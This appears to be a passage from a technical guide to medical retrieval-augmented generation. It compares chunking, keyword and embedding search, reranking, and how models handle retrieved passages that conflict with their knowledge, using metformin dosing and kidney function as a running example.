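Lin and Du's larger comparison favours something simpler. They used a search that combines keywords and embeddings, and counted how often the right page appeared in the top five:

| Unit | Right page in top five | Characters in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 500-character pieces | 80.4% | 2,499 |
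| Split at headings | 87.4% | 2,121 |
| Whole pages | 88.9% | 12,111 |
| Sections, table rows, flowchart arrows and recommendations | 87.9% | 3,222 |

The differences among the last three methods were too small to be significant, and splitting at headings used the least text. The elaborate method did better on tables. It put the exact table element in the top five for 74.7% of table questions, against 50.6% when the software stored each element without its context. On questions about ordinary prose it did worse (43.6% against 53.5%), because its sections combined several paragraphs. Lin and Du measured only retrieval, so it is still unknown whether the answers would improve. On this evidence, a builder should split prose at its headings, cut long sections further, and store tables row by row with their column headings.

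How documents are split matters much less when they are short. Li and Zhu compared separate passages, overlapping passages, and a method that searches small passages but returns the larger ones around them. Average scores over three sets of tasks were 46.7, 47.1 and 47.5, compared with 37.8 without retrieval. Their corpus consisted mainly of abstracts, which have few places where a cut could do harm. They also used Llama 2, a model from 2023. Textbooks are more easily harmed by poor splitting. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, retrieval succeeded for 10 of 10 test questions when an anaesthesia textbook was split by meaning, and for 8 when it was split into fixed-size passages. The test was small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

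A builder can avoid splitting documents if the model accepts very long prompts. The system in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* searches short generated summaries of 627 guidelines, then gives the model the full text of the best-matching guidelines, about six at a time. This keeps each rule with its heading, but each case uses up to 256,000 tokens of guideline text.

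### Labelling passages with metadata

Metadata are facts about a passage that the software stores alongside it. They let a system exclude passages before it searches, and they tell the model and the doctor what they are reading. For the metformin rule, they might look like this:

| Field | Value | Error it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Effective date | 26 February 2025 | Using the old creatinine rule |
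| Issuing body and country | US label, approved by FDA | Applying European dosing |
| Population | Type 2 diabetes, reduced kidney function | Applying a rule to the wrong patients |
| Strength of evidence | Regulatory requirement, no grade | Treating an expert opinion as equal to a rule |
| Status | Current | Citing a withdrawn version |

Issuing bodies grade evidence on different scales, so it is safer to store the original grade with the name of the body than to convert everything to one scale. Simple pattern matching can find some grades automatically, but its results can be uneven across languages. Lin and Du's patterns picked out recommendations in 6.6% of their English passages and 2.7% of their Chinese ones. The patient population is harder to extract because a guideline may state it only once, near the start. The 627-guideline system addresses this by generating summaries that name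 each document's target patients.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested filtering by subject label in *Korean Medical Consultation With Open-Weight Large Language Models*. They built a Korean corpus of 487,277 passages from hospital websites, textbooks, government drug data and the health pages of search engines. A language model picked out the diseases, symptoms and drugs in each question, and the system used them to narrow the search. Five models answered 226 questions, and their answers were scored from 1 to 5 for accuracy, safety and helpfulness. The table gives the average scores.

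| Model | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval with filter | p-value, filter against no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25 | 4.28 | 4.37 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.79 | 3.80 | 4.10 | below 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.79 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 4.43 | 4.46 | 4.51 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.42 | 4.34 | 4.48 | 0.14 |

Plain retrieval had almost no effect, but filtering raised every score. One patient wrote at length about weight loss, low mood and a clean colonoscopy. The search returned a page on a rare lung disease without the filter and a page on depression with it. Filtering seems most useful for long, rambling questions like this one.

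The statistics are weaker than they look. Choi and colleagues compared filtered retrieval with no retrieval but never tested it directly against plain retrieval. The p-values are also odd, because the paper describes two-sided tests but at least one value looks one-sided. Gemma's score fell by 0.08 with plain retrieval, and the reported p-value was at least 0.99, which is what a one-sided test would give. If the tests were one-sided, the results for Llama and gpt-oss would not be significant on a two-sided test. It is also unclear who did the scoring. According to the abstract, it was an emergency physician, but in the methods the physician supplies guidelines for the answers, and there is a scoring prompt of the kind written for an LLM judge, a language model that grades another's answers. Mistral's gain is large enough to remain credible despite most of these doubts.

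A filter can also remove the right passage. In another of the paper's examples, someone asked why their mother's blood had looked black during an infusion and mentioned that she had diabetes. The filter steered the search to a general page on diabetes, which doesn't address the question. Choi and colleagues did not measure how often such extraction errors spoiled an answer. It therefore makes sense to use strict filters only for facts that are certain, such as the country or whether a document is current, and to use guessed topics to raise a passage's rank without excluding the others.

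### Removing duplicates and replacing old versions

Duplicate passages take up places in the top-k results that other useful passages could fill. The FDA's 2016 notice listed 21 brand-name products containing metformin, and there are also generic versions. Since every label must carry the same kidney rules, a search could return five copies of one paragraph and leave out the section on doses.

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing the text after removing differences in spacing and capitals. For near-copies, software can measure how many short runs of words two passages share. Merging passages on this basis is risky for medical rules, because an old label and a new one may differ only in a single number, such as 45 in the old and 35 in the new. The software should compare numbers, dates and negatives before merging anything, and keep the current version when they differ.

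A corpus also ages. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* used guidelines and consensus documents dated from 2012 to 2024, all in one index. A guideline from 2012 may still be in force, so age alone is a poor reason to delete it, and someone has to find out whether a later document replaced it. A workable procedure for updates is:

1. Keep a register of every document, with its source, version, effective date and the person responsible for it.
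2. Check each source on a schedule. For journal articles, include PubMed's retraction notices.
3. Compare the new version with the old one and show a clinician what changed. Some publishers help with this. The front of sanofi-aventis Canada's *GLUCOPHAGE (Metformin hydrochloride Tablets)* (2026) lists a change to the section on warnings and precautions, dated April 2026.
4. Add the new passages and remove the old ones in a single step, so that no question is answered from both or from neither.
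5. Delete anything the software derived from the old version, such as generated headings, summaries and stored answers.
6. Rerun the test questions that depend on the changed text, and move the old version to an archive outside the search.

The archive lets a hospital reconstruct what an earlier answer relied on. Human judgement is needed when a new guideline replaces only one chapter of its predecessor, because the remaining passages should stay. It is also needed when a journal retracts a trial, because the reviews and guidelines that relied on the trial remain in the corpus without a warning.

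### Patient records

A patient's record contains the two facts needed for the metformin question: their latest eGFR and whether they already take the drug. Many people write the record in a hurry over many years, and almost none of it is edited. The builder can put all of a short record in the prompt, but a longer one needs its own index.

Notes about two people with diabetes can have nearly identical embeddings, so a similarity search can retrieve the wrong person's results. To prevent this, the builder should give each patient a separate index or filter by patient identity before searching. The system must also check the user's permissions on every query, because permissions change and some notes, such as psychiatric ones, often have tighter limits.

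Clinicians often start a note by copying the previous one. An eGFR of 52 measured in 2024 can then reappear in dozens of later notes, some dated 2026, and these copies can fill the top-k retrieved passages. Software can store a repeated sentence once, with the dates of its first and last appearance. It should also keep the original notes, because a repeated line such as "takes metformin" may still be true or may be long out of date.

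Medical abbreviations can be ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. The software can add the likely expansion to help the search, but it should keep the original abbreviation so that a wrong guess stays visible.

**Time and laboratory values.** A retriever that ranks by similarity does not favor this month's eGFR over one from two years ago. Hospitals store test results in database tables with a value, a unit and a time, so the system can fetch the latest results with an ordinary database query and add them to the prompt as a short dated list (for example, eGFR values of 52, 44 and 38), along with current prescriptions. This also helps show whether the doctor is asking about starting a drug or continuing it. Passages from notes should include both the date of the event and the date of writing, and should be given to the model in chronological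 order.

Whether a search finds a long note can depend on which part of it the software embeds. In *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction*, the retriever BGE-base scored 0.872 when it embedded the beginning of each clinical document and 0.790 when it embedded the end, on a scale where 1 means the right document always came first. A discharge summary usually opens with the reason for admission and ends with the medication plan, and answering the metformin question requires the plan. Splitting notes at their section headings keeps both parts searchable.

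**De-identification.** A doctor treating the patient needs the real record, but developers and outside companies usually should not have it, so the hospital removes names, addresses and other identifiers before sharing it with them. Deleting the dates would destroy the order of events, so the hospital can instead shift all of one patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals. The index still needs protection because software misses some identifiers in free text and embeddings can reveal part of the text they were made from.

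Some systems search notes by clinical entity, meaning a named drug, disease or test, rather than by overall similarity. One is CLEAR (clinical entity augmented retrieval), which extracts facts from clinical notes. It identifies the entities in a question, adds synonyms and related terms, and retrieves the passages that mention them, so the model reads a few relevant lines from each note. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists CLEAR among the systems built on BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text.

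For the metformin patient, an entity search would look for "metformin", "Glucophage" and "Janumet", which combines metformin with another diabetes drug. A plain keyword search for "metformin" could miss someone who takes Janumet and treat them as a new patient. Entity search can still miss a note that says only "stopped her diabetes tablets". It also finds "never took metformin" as readily as "takes metformin", so the model has to tell them apart.

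## Finding the right passages

Once the passages are stored and labelled, the retriever picks the few that will go into the prompt. A keyword search looks for passages that share words with the question, and an embedding search for those with a similar meaning. The two methods make different mistakes, so many systems combine them and then reorder the results with a slower, more accurate model.

### Keyword search

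The standard keyword method is BM25. It scores a passage *p* for a query *q* by adding up one number for each query word *t*:

score(q, p) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

- **IDF(t)**, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 10,000 passages, "metformin" would have a weight of 3.9 if it appeared in 200 of them, and "start" would have a weight of 1.2 if it appeared in 3,000.
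- **f** is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and **k₁** limits how much repetition counts. If k₁ is 0.9 and the passage is of average length, one mention multiplies the word's weight by 1, two mentions by 1.31 and ten by only 1.74.
- **L** is the length of the passage, **L_avg** is the average length, and **b** sets the penalty for long passages, which contain more words by chance. If b is 0.4, a single mention in a passage of twice the average length counts for 0.84 instead of 1.

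Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) used these values of k₁ and b in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, a large comparison of medical retrieval methods.

Suppose the doctor types "Should a patient with type 2 diabetes and an eGFR of 38 start metformin?" Section 2.3 of the label scores well on "eGFR", which is a rare word. It scores nothing on "start", because it has "initiation" instead. Section 2.1, which gives the starting dose, does score on "start" if the software treats "start" and "starting" as the same word. The "38" matches neither section.

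### Embedding search

Embedding search compares the question's list of numbers with each passage's list, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = Σ qᵢpᵢ / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list when drawn as an arrow. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0. "Start metformin" and "initiation of metformin" should have similar embeddings, so section 2.3 no longer ranks lower because of its wording.

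One embedding has to represent everything in a passage, which limits what the search can return. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed embedding length, some collections contain combinations of k documents that no query can return as the top k results. The proof does not predict which kinds of combination will fail, so its practical importance for a medical corpus is unclear.

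### How a retriever learns: MedCPT

A language model trained on medical text still needs training in how to search. PubMedBERT, which was trained on PubMed articles, scored between 0.004 and 0.059 on four biomedical search tests, where 1 is a perfect ranking. In *MedCPT*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained PubMedBERT further on matching pairs of queries and articles, and the resulting retriever scored between 0.123 and 0.724 on the same tests.

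The team, at the US National Library of Medicine, took the pairs from PubMed's search logs for 2020 to 2022. If someone typed a query and clicked on an article, the two counted as a match. After removing searches for particular authors and journals, the team had 87 million queries and 255 million pairs. Each training step worked as follows:

1. The software took 32 queries, each with an article that a user had clicked on.
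2. One encoder turned the queries into embeddings, and another did the same for the articles' titles and abstracts.
3. For each query, the software compared the score of the clicked article with the scores of the other 31 articles, which it assumed were irrelevant.
4. It adjusted both encoders to raise the score of the clicked article relative to the others.

The quantity that training reduces is called a contrastive loss:

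loss = −ln( exp(s⁺) / Σ exp(s) )

Here s⁺ is the clicked article's score and the sum runs over all 32 articles. The fraction is the probability the model gives to the clicked article. The loss is 0.11 when this probability is 0.9 and rises to 2.3 when it is 0.1. The team also trained the model in the other direction, to pick the right query for each article, and gave more weight to pairs with more clicks.

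Clicks are plentiful but imperfect evidence of relevance, because people click on a promising title before they know whether the article answers their question. Also, about 79 million of the 87 million queries were simple keyword searches, which don't look much like a doctor's description of a case. Jin and colleagues found that the retriever needed at least 150 million pairs to beat BM25 consistently, and no single hospital has that many searches to learn from.

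### Where the two methods fail in medicine

| Problem | Keyword search | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Misses "initiation" when the query has "start" | Usually finds it |
| Abbreviations | Treats "MI" and "myocardial infarction" as unrelated | May connect them, or choose the wrong meaning |
| Drug names | Misses "Glucophage" when the query has "metformin" | May return a different drug with a similar name or use |
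| Negation | Gives "no" and "not" little weight because they are so common | Places opposite statements about one topic close together |
| Exact numbers | Matches "38" only with "38" | Barely separates passages that differ only in a number |

Jin and colleagues give examples of failures by both MedCPT and other search tools. For the query "lead heart damage", PubMed, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar returned articles containing the phrase "lead to" or the verb "leads". MedCPT returned articles about lead poisoning and the leads of implanted heart devices. But when a user searched for the gene MAP3K3, MedCPT also returned articles that mentioned only MAP3K7. Confusing two drug names in the same way could be dangerous.

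**Negation.** *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated claims to existing search collections and measured how well the top 20 results covered the relevant material. On one measure of coverage, BM25, a keyword search method, lost 17% of its score, and two embedding models lost 22% and 25%. On another, all three lost between 21% and 24%. Embeddings may be somewhat more sensitive to negation, but switching to keyword search does not solve the problem.

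In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) argue more strongly for keyword search, though their results only partly support it. They built systems to find abstracts that support or contradict a medical claim, and tested them on 188 claims, including 64 with contradicting evidence. On those 64, plain BM25 scored 0.109, where 1 means the first result was always right. They then searched deeper and kept only sentences with a negative phrase such as "no evidence of". With both changes, BM25 scored 0.750 and an embedding search scored 0.766, so the choice of retriever made little difference.

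Their evidence that embeddings lose negation comes from another system, which scored 0.023. But that system also searched with 25 negative versions of each claim and ranked the results with a different formula, so its low score may not be due to the embeddings. The filter was not enough on a larger scale either. In an official test on all of PubMed, the BM25 system scored only 8.57 out of 100 for finding contradictions, which still placed second among the teams.

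**Numbers.** In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), Deng, Duan and colleagues gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers that differed only in the number. The models ranked the right answer higher 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For two-digit whole numbers, like an eGFR of 38, the average was 52.5%. The questions were synthetic and about finance, but there is little reason to expect the same models to do much better with kidney function. *TabEmbed* (2026) tested conditions such as "greater than 500" and found that similarity scores from a newer model, Qwen3-Embedding, often had little relation to whether a number met the condition.

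For the metformin question, the retriever should therefore return the whole kidney section and leave the language model to work out that 38 lies between 30 and 45. If the software stores each row of a table separately, the search may return the row for an eGFR below 30 instead. A builder can prevent this by returning every row of a small table whenever one matches.

### Combining the two searches

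Hybrid search runs both methods and merges their results. The scores are hard to add directly, because a cosine can't exceed 1 while a BM25 score has no fixed upper limit. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each passage's position in the two lists:

score(p) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of p in each list)

For example, suppose the two searches rank these sections of the metformin label as follows:

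| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2.1, doses | 1 | 8 | 1/61 + 1/68 | 0.0311 |
| Section 2.3, kidney function | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 | 0.0320 |

Section 2.3 wins because both searches rank it fairly high, though neither ranks it first. Without the constant 60, section 2.1 would score 1/1 + 1/8 = 1.13 and section 2.3 would score 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83, so section 2.1 would win because one search ranked it first.

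Rewarding agreement can also rank a passage too low when only one search finds it. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, which is less than the 2/120, or 0.0167, for a passage that comes 60th in both. This could hurt a search for a rare brand name that only the keyword method matches. Builders can reduce the risk by merging shorter lists, or by always keeping the first few results from each search.

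Li and Zhu instead added the similarity scores from the two searches, with a 3:1 weighting. Their hybrid search averaged 47.5 across three sets of tasks, slightly above embeddings alone (46.6) and further above BM25 alone (40.9). A hybrid can also combine two embedding models. *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, combines MedCPT with the general model BGE-base.

### Reranking a short list

A retriever embeds each passage before receiving the question, so it can't account for how particular words in the two relate. Rerankers can, because they are usually cross-encoders, models that process the question and one passage together and score the pair. If the question is about starting metformin and a passage covers only patients who already take it, a cross-encoder is more likely to detect the mismatch.

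Cross-encoders are slow because they have to process every passage again for each new question. If scoring each passage took 5 milliseconds, 100 passages would take half a second, while the 23.9 million PubMed abstracts in Li and Zhu's corpus would take 33 hours. Systems therefore rerank only the retriever's top results, often the first 100.

MedCPT includes a reranker as well as a retriever. Jin and colleagues trained the reranker on 18 million pairs from the more difficult queries. As examples of wrong answers, they used articles the retriever had ranked between 50th and 200th, because these resemble the near misses a reranker has to sort out. On five biomedical search tests, the retriever alone averaged 0.443, slightly below BM25's 0.454. Adding the reranker raised the average to 0.510. A small general-purpose reranker raised BM25's average to 0.497.

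But reranking can make results worse. *When Cases Get Rare* tested two rerankers on long descriptions of unusual patients and measured how often the right case report appeared in the top ten results. The figures below are relative changes.

| Retriever | With MedCPT's reranker | With BGE-reranker-large |
|---|---|---|
| All-MiniLM (small, general) | +61.3% | −8.4% |
| MedCPT | +26.8% | −10.1% |
| BMRetriever (medical) | +7.4% | −36.8% |
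| BGE-large (general) | +0.2% | −38.6% |

MedCPT's reranker helped weak retrievers most and had almost no effect on the best one. The general reranker worsened the results of all 14 embedding retrievers on this measure. The reason is unclear, but long questions are difficult for any reranker with a length limit. MedCPT's reranker accepts at most 512 tokens for the question and passage together, and the questions in this benchmark averaged 481.

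A reranker also can't recover a passage that is missing from its list. BGE-large placed the right report in its top 100 for 96.4% of the questions, so even a perfect reranker would have failed on the other 3.6%.

### Rewriting the query

The simplest way to improve a query is to add related terms, which can bring missing passages into the list. For the metformin question, software could use a medical dictionary or a language model to add "initiation", "Glucophage" and "estimated glomerular filtration rate". *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a model for the brand names of a generic drug. The prompt specifies drugs for illnesses of the nervous system, to avoid similarly named products from other fields. Added terms help keyword search most, but too many will bring in irrelevant passages.

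Long cases usually need to be split into separate questions. A doctor might describe a patient's diabetes, kidney function, heart failure and upcoming scan, then ask what to prescribe. A single embedding of all this text blends several topics. A language model can turn the case into questions such as "Can a patient with an eGFR of 38 start metformin?" and "Should metformin be stopped before a contrast scan?" The system then searches for each question and merges the results.

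The full case may still be useful for reranking. Sahoo and colleagues searched PubMed with only the short question, then reranked 1,000 abstracts against a longer description of what the user wanted to know. They changed the prompt at the same time, so it is unclear how much the reranking contributed.

Another technique is to have the language model answer the question without any documents, then add this draft answer to the search query. A drach such as "initiation of metformin is not recommended at this level of kidney function" is much closer to the label's wording than the doctor's question is. Even a wrong draft can contain the right vocabulary. But a draft based on the old creatinine rule could steer the search towards outdated documents, so it becomes more important to remove old labels from the corpus.

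Li and Zhu compared the options while keeping the rest of the system the same:

| Query | Average score | PubMedQA | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 43.5 | 51.6 | 11.0 |
| Rewritten, with sub-questions | 45.2 | 54.5 | 11.4 |
| Original question plus draft answer | 47.5 | 56.9 | 14.3 |

Searching with a draft answer gave the largest gain, but it made the system 30% slower than searching with the original question. Models newer than the Llama 2 model Li and Zhu used write better drafts but also need retrieval less, so the gain could now be larger or smaller.

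Li and Zhu also trained a small classifier to decide whether a question needed a search at all. This raised the average score from 46.5 to 47.5 and cut the time from 20.7 to 14.3 seconds. However, the classifier was only about 64% accurate. Always choosing "no search" would have been right about 82% of the time, because only 17.9% of the questions in its dataset needed retrieval. Skipping the search also has a serious drawback in a clinical system, because it leaves the doctor without a source to check.

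### Do medical embeddings work better than general ones?

One might expect a retriever trained on medical text to win, but recent comparisons don't show a consistent advantage.

| Study and measure | BM25 | General embeddings | Medical embeddings | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Cases Get Rare*: right report ranked first | 56.0% | 64.3% (BGE-large) | 60.6% (BMRetriever); 20.8% (MedCPT) | Not tested |
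| Li and Zhu: average task score | 40.9 | 46.6 (BGE-base) | Not tested alone | 47.5 with BGE-base; 45.6 with MedCPT |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues: exam accuracy, averaged over five models | 78.5% | Not tested | 78.7% (MedCPT) | 78.6% with MedCPT |

*When Cases Get Rare* tests retrieval most directly. Retrievers had to find the published case report behind each of 639 questions, searching among 53,617 reports. The researchers had changed details such as the patient's age and replaced some medical terms with synonyms. BM25 still beat 12 of the 14 embedding models, probably because a long case description contains many rare words. MedCPT's very low score may be unfair, because the model needs separate encoders for queries and documents, and the results list only the query encoder.

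Better searching did not always produce better answers. With five retrieved reports, GPT-5.2 answered 82.2% of the questions correctly using BGE-large and 80.1% using BM25. The choice of search method mattered more for MedGemma, a smaller medical model, which scored 59.8% with BGE-large and 50.7% with BM25.

In Li and Zhu's tests, the best embedding model depended on the task. MedCPT scored slightly higher than BGE-base, a general model, on PubMedQA (57.1 against 56.9), where the questions come from PubMed abstracts like those MedCPT was trained on. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, MedCPT scored lower than BGE-base (55.6 against 59.7). GTE-base, another general model, was within 0.7 points of BGE-base on every task.

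Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested four retrieval methods with five open-weight models and four document collections. TF-IDF, an older keyword method that lacks BM25's adjustments for repetition and length, had the highest average on the multiple-choice tests, at 78.8%, but the differences between the averages are too small to matter. For individual combinations of model and collection, the gap between the best and worst method reached about 4.5 points, although they describe such gaps in the text as 1 to 2 points. Exam questions are also a weak test of a retriever, because a model can answer correctly from its training even when the passages are poor.

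The way researchers write test queries can also affect the ranking. *Towards Domain Specification of Embedding Models in Medicine* (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase sentences and tested whether a model could find the originals. This measures whether a model recognises synonyms, but a passage can closely resemble a question without answering it.

No retriever is best in every case. A sensible first version would combine BM25 with a strong general embedding model. The builder should then test a medical embedding model and a reranker as replacements or additions, changing one component at a time. The test questions should come from the system's users and include some with brand names, abbreviations or numbers near a threshold.

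### Training on hospital records: the Essen study

Most medical retrievers were trained on published articles, which look very different from hospital notes. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever on 400,000 German documents from University Hospital Essen: 100,000 each of radiology reports, discharge letters, pathology reports and operation notes.

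The hospital had no search logs like PubMed's, so the team generated the queries. They split the documents into passages of up to 450 characters and had a language model write five question-answer pairs for each. After automatic format checks, 11 million pairs remained. The team used 80% of them to fine-tune multilingual-e5-large, a general embedding model, which took about eight days on one H100 chip. A physician checked 200 training pairs and found that 18% had answers the passage did not support and another 6% had medical errors.

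The researchers then searched 173,933 passages from 26,358 patients who were not in the training data. They scored the top 100 results by mean average precision, which is higher when more of the relevant passages appear near the top. The fine-tuned model scored 0.27, compared with 0.14 for the original and 0.11 for BGE-M3, another general model. Another version, trained on records in which names and other identifiers had been replaced, scored 0.25. That is encouraging for hospitals that want to share a model, and the Essen team has published this version.

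The size of the gain is less certain than these scores suggest. To find questions with several correct passages, Arzideh and colleagues looked for questions that the language model had generated more than once. This favoured generic questions such as "What is the diagnosis?", and a passage about one patient could count as correct for a question written about another. The same language model also wrote the training and test questions, so the retriever may partly have learned that model's style. The researchers did not compare their retriever with BM25 or add a reranker.

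The advantage almost disappeared when the system searched only one patient's documents, as a doctor normally would. The fine-tuned model's answers scored 0.781 for similarity to the reference answers, compared with 0.778 for the original model's. The team did not test whether this difference was statistically significant. The score for ranking relevant passages above irrelevant ones rose from 0.87 to 0.92, but the better ranking barely changed the answers. Each patient typically had fewer than 30 passages and the system retrieved three, so the original model already found most of the passages needed for the answers.

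A hospital would therefore gain little from training its own embedding model just to search the metformin patient's short record. Training is easier to justify for searches across many patients, such as finding everyone who stopped metformin because of declining kidney function. Even then, the hospital should first compare the trained model with a hybrid search on questions its own staff have written.

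## Answering from the passages

The retriever returns a ranked list of passages. The builder decides how many of them the model reads, in what order and with what instructions. Poor choices can lead to a bad answer even when the search has found section 2.3 of the metformin label.

### How many passages to pass on

A longer list of passages is more likely to include the one with the answer. This matters most for questions that need many separate facts. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation vs. Long-Context Input for Clinical Reasoning over EHRs* (Myers, Dligach and colleagues, 2025), models listed the scans and X-rays from a hospital stay. When the number of short passages rose from 20 to 60, the F1 score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which penalises both missed and false items, rose from 61 to 73 out of 100. The same increase made little difference on another task, dating a patient's antibiotics.

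Passages further down the list are less likely to be useful. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts judged only 22% of the top 16 passages relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage. Irrelevant text can also lower accuracy. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents into the search results, accuracy dropped substantially for nearly every model, sometimes below its level without retrieval. *MRAG* also reports that accuracy falls as a larger k brings in irrelevant documents. *CARE-RAG* (2025) cites evidence that a little noise occasionally helps, but the reported gains are slight.

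For the metformin question, a closely related passage is more dangerous than an unrelated one, because a model could answer with the rule on stopping metformin around scans instead of the rule on starting it.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both effects of a longer list of passages. They gave models a passage containing the answer, then added the four most similar other documents. On drug doses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 82% and Claude Opus's from 83% to 72%. But when the first passage contained a false answer and the model knew the right one, the extra documents made GPT-4o less likely to repeat the error. Across all subjects, it repeated the error 58% of the time with one document and 38% with five.

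About five passages is a reasonable starting point for a question that depends on one rule, but a question that asks for a complete list needs more. The builder should try several values of k, the number of passages, on real questions.

### Filtering out irrelevant passages

A filter discards weak passages before they reach the prompt. The kind that needs the least compute drops every passage below a set similarity or reranker score. The cut-off has to suit the model, so Almanac's 0.83 may not work with another embedding model. A small language model can instead classify each passage as helpful or unhelpful for the question. This is slower, but it can reject a passage about continuing metformin when the question is about starting it.

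Judging passages one at a time can discard passages that are useful only together. Suppose one guideline passage advises against starting a drug in "stage 3b" kidney disease, and another defines stage 3b as an eGFR of 30 to 44. Neither passage alone answers whether to start the drug at a given eGFR, so a strict filter might discard both. It is safer to discard only clear mismatches, then measure the effect on answers when testing the pipeline.

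If no passage survives the filter, the software can report that it found no evidence without calling the main model.

### Order and source details

In 2023, the order of passages seemed very important. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, moved the relevant information through a long prompt and found that models often did best when it was near the beginning or end, and that accuracy dropped significantly when it was in the middle. A 2025 paper with the same main title traces the pattern to training. Training on tasks that require information from far back favours the beginning of the text, training on tasks that require recent information favours the end, and a model trained on both makes less use of the middle.

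The effect is now small in the strongest models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put one useful document among 20 and tested it in five positions, with 500 questions per language. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst positions.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (small) | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
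| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

With 500 questions, chance could explain much of a two-point gap. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports a simpler test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash found all 26 planted facts wherever they were in the prompt, even when the prompt was close to the maximum length. The order of the passages is still worth testing if a hospital uses a small model or works in a language other than English.

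The effect may be even weaker with real search results. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work showing that position makes little difference when distracting passages also occupy the favoured positions. Putting the top-ranked passages at both ends of the prompt, a common remedy, is therefore unlikely to help much.

The position of the question can matter more. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed maths problems in the middle of prompts of about 8,000 tokens. A Qwen model solved 4% of them and Kimi K2.5 solved 40%. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. A good default is to list the passages in rank order and put the question last.

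Each passage in the prompt should include its stored title, section, country and date, and a short identifier that the model can cite. In their antibiotic task, Myers and colleagues included the time of each patient note because the models had to work out when each drug started and stopped.

### When a passage contradicts parametric knowledge

A retrieved passage sometimes conflicts with what the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues tested this with 1,294 questions, including 249 on drug doses. They first asked each question without a document to get the model's answer from training alone. They then supplied a document containing the answer, either unchanged or altered. The altered doses ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

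| Model | Followed a wrong passage when its own answer was right | Followed a right passage when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |

The models were good at using the passages to correct their own wrong answers, but they also accepted many errors from the passages. They followed a passage less often when they were more confident in their own answer, or when the passage differed more from it. In one example, the true maximum dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 30 mg, and GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. It answered 45 mg when the passage gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Models are therefore more likely to accept a plausible error, such as an outdated eGFR limit, than an absurd one.

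These models date from 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to medical questions and counted how often a correct answer became wrong. This happened to 51.5% of correct answers on average across 11 model set-ups. The rate was 36.1% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning effort and 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with high effort. False statements attributed to an authority, such as a guideline, made correct answers wrong 69.5% of the time.

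The average fell to 18.7% when the prompt included a true statement supporting the right answer, even though it then contained false statements supporting all the other options. Stronger commercial models stayed below 10%. Retrieving the current label alongside an outdated one is thus much safer than retrieving only the outdated one. The false statements were written to mislead, so ordinary search results should cause fewer errors. Clinical reviewers agreed that the original answer still held in only 84% of the items they checked, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

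Models can accept even absurd evidence if a whole document supports it. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with things such as heroin or a bowling ball. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini, mostly drew the same conclusions as from the real reports. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the substitutions raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points. The questions asked what the given studies showed, so the answers were faithful to the text, but a doctor would expect a warning.

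Small models can also make the opposite mistake of keeping a wrong answer despite a correct passage. In *HealthContradict* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did this in 66.5% of cases, and Meditron3-8B, a medical version of the same model, did so in 38.3%.

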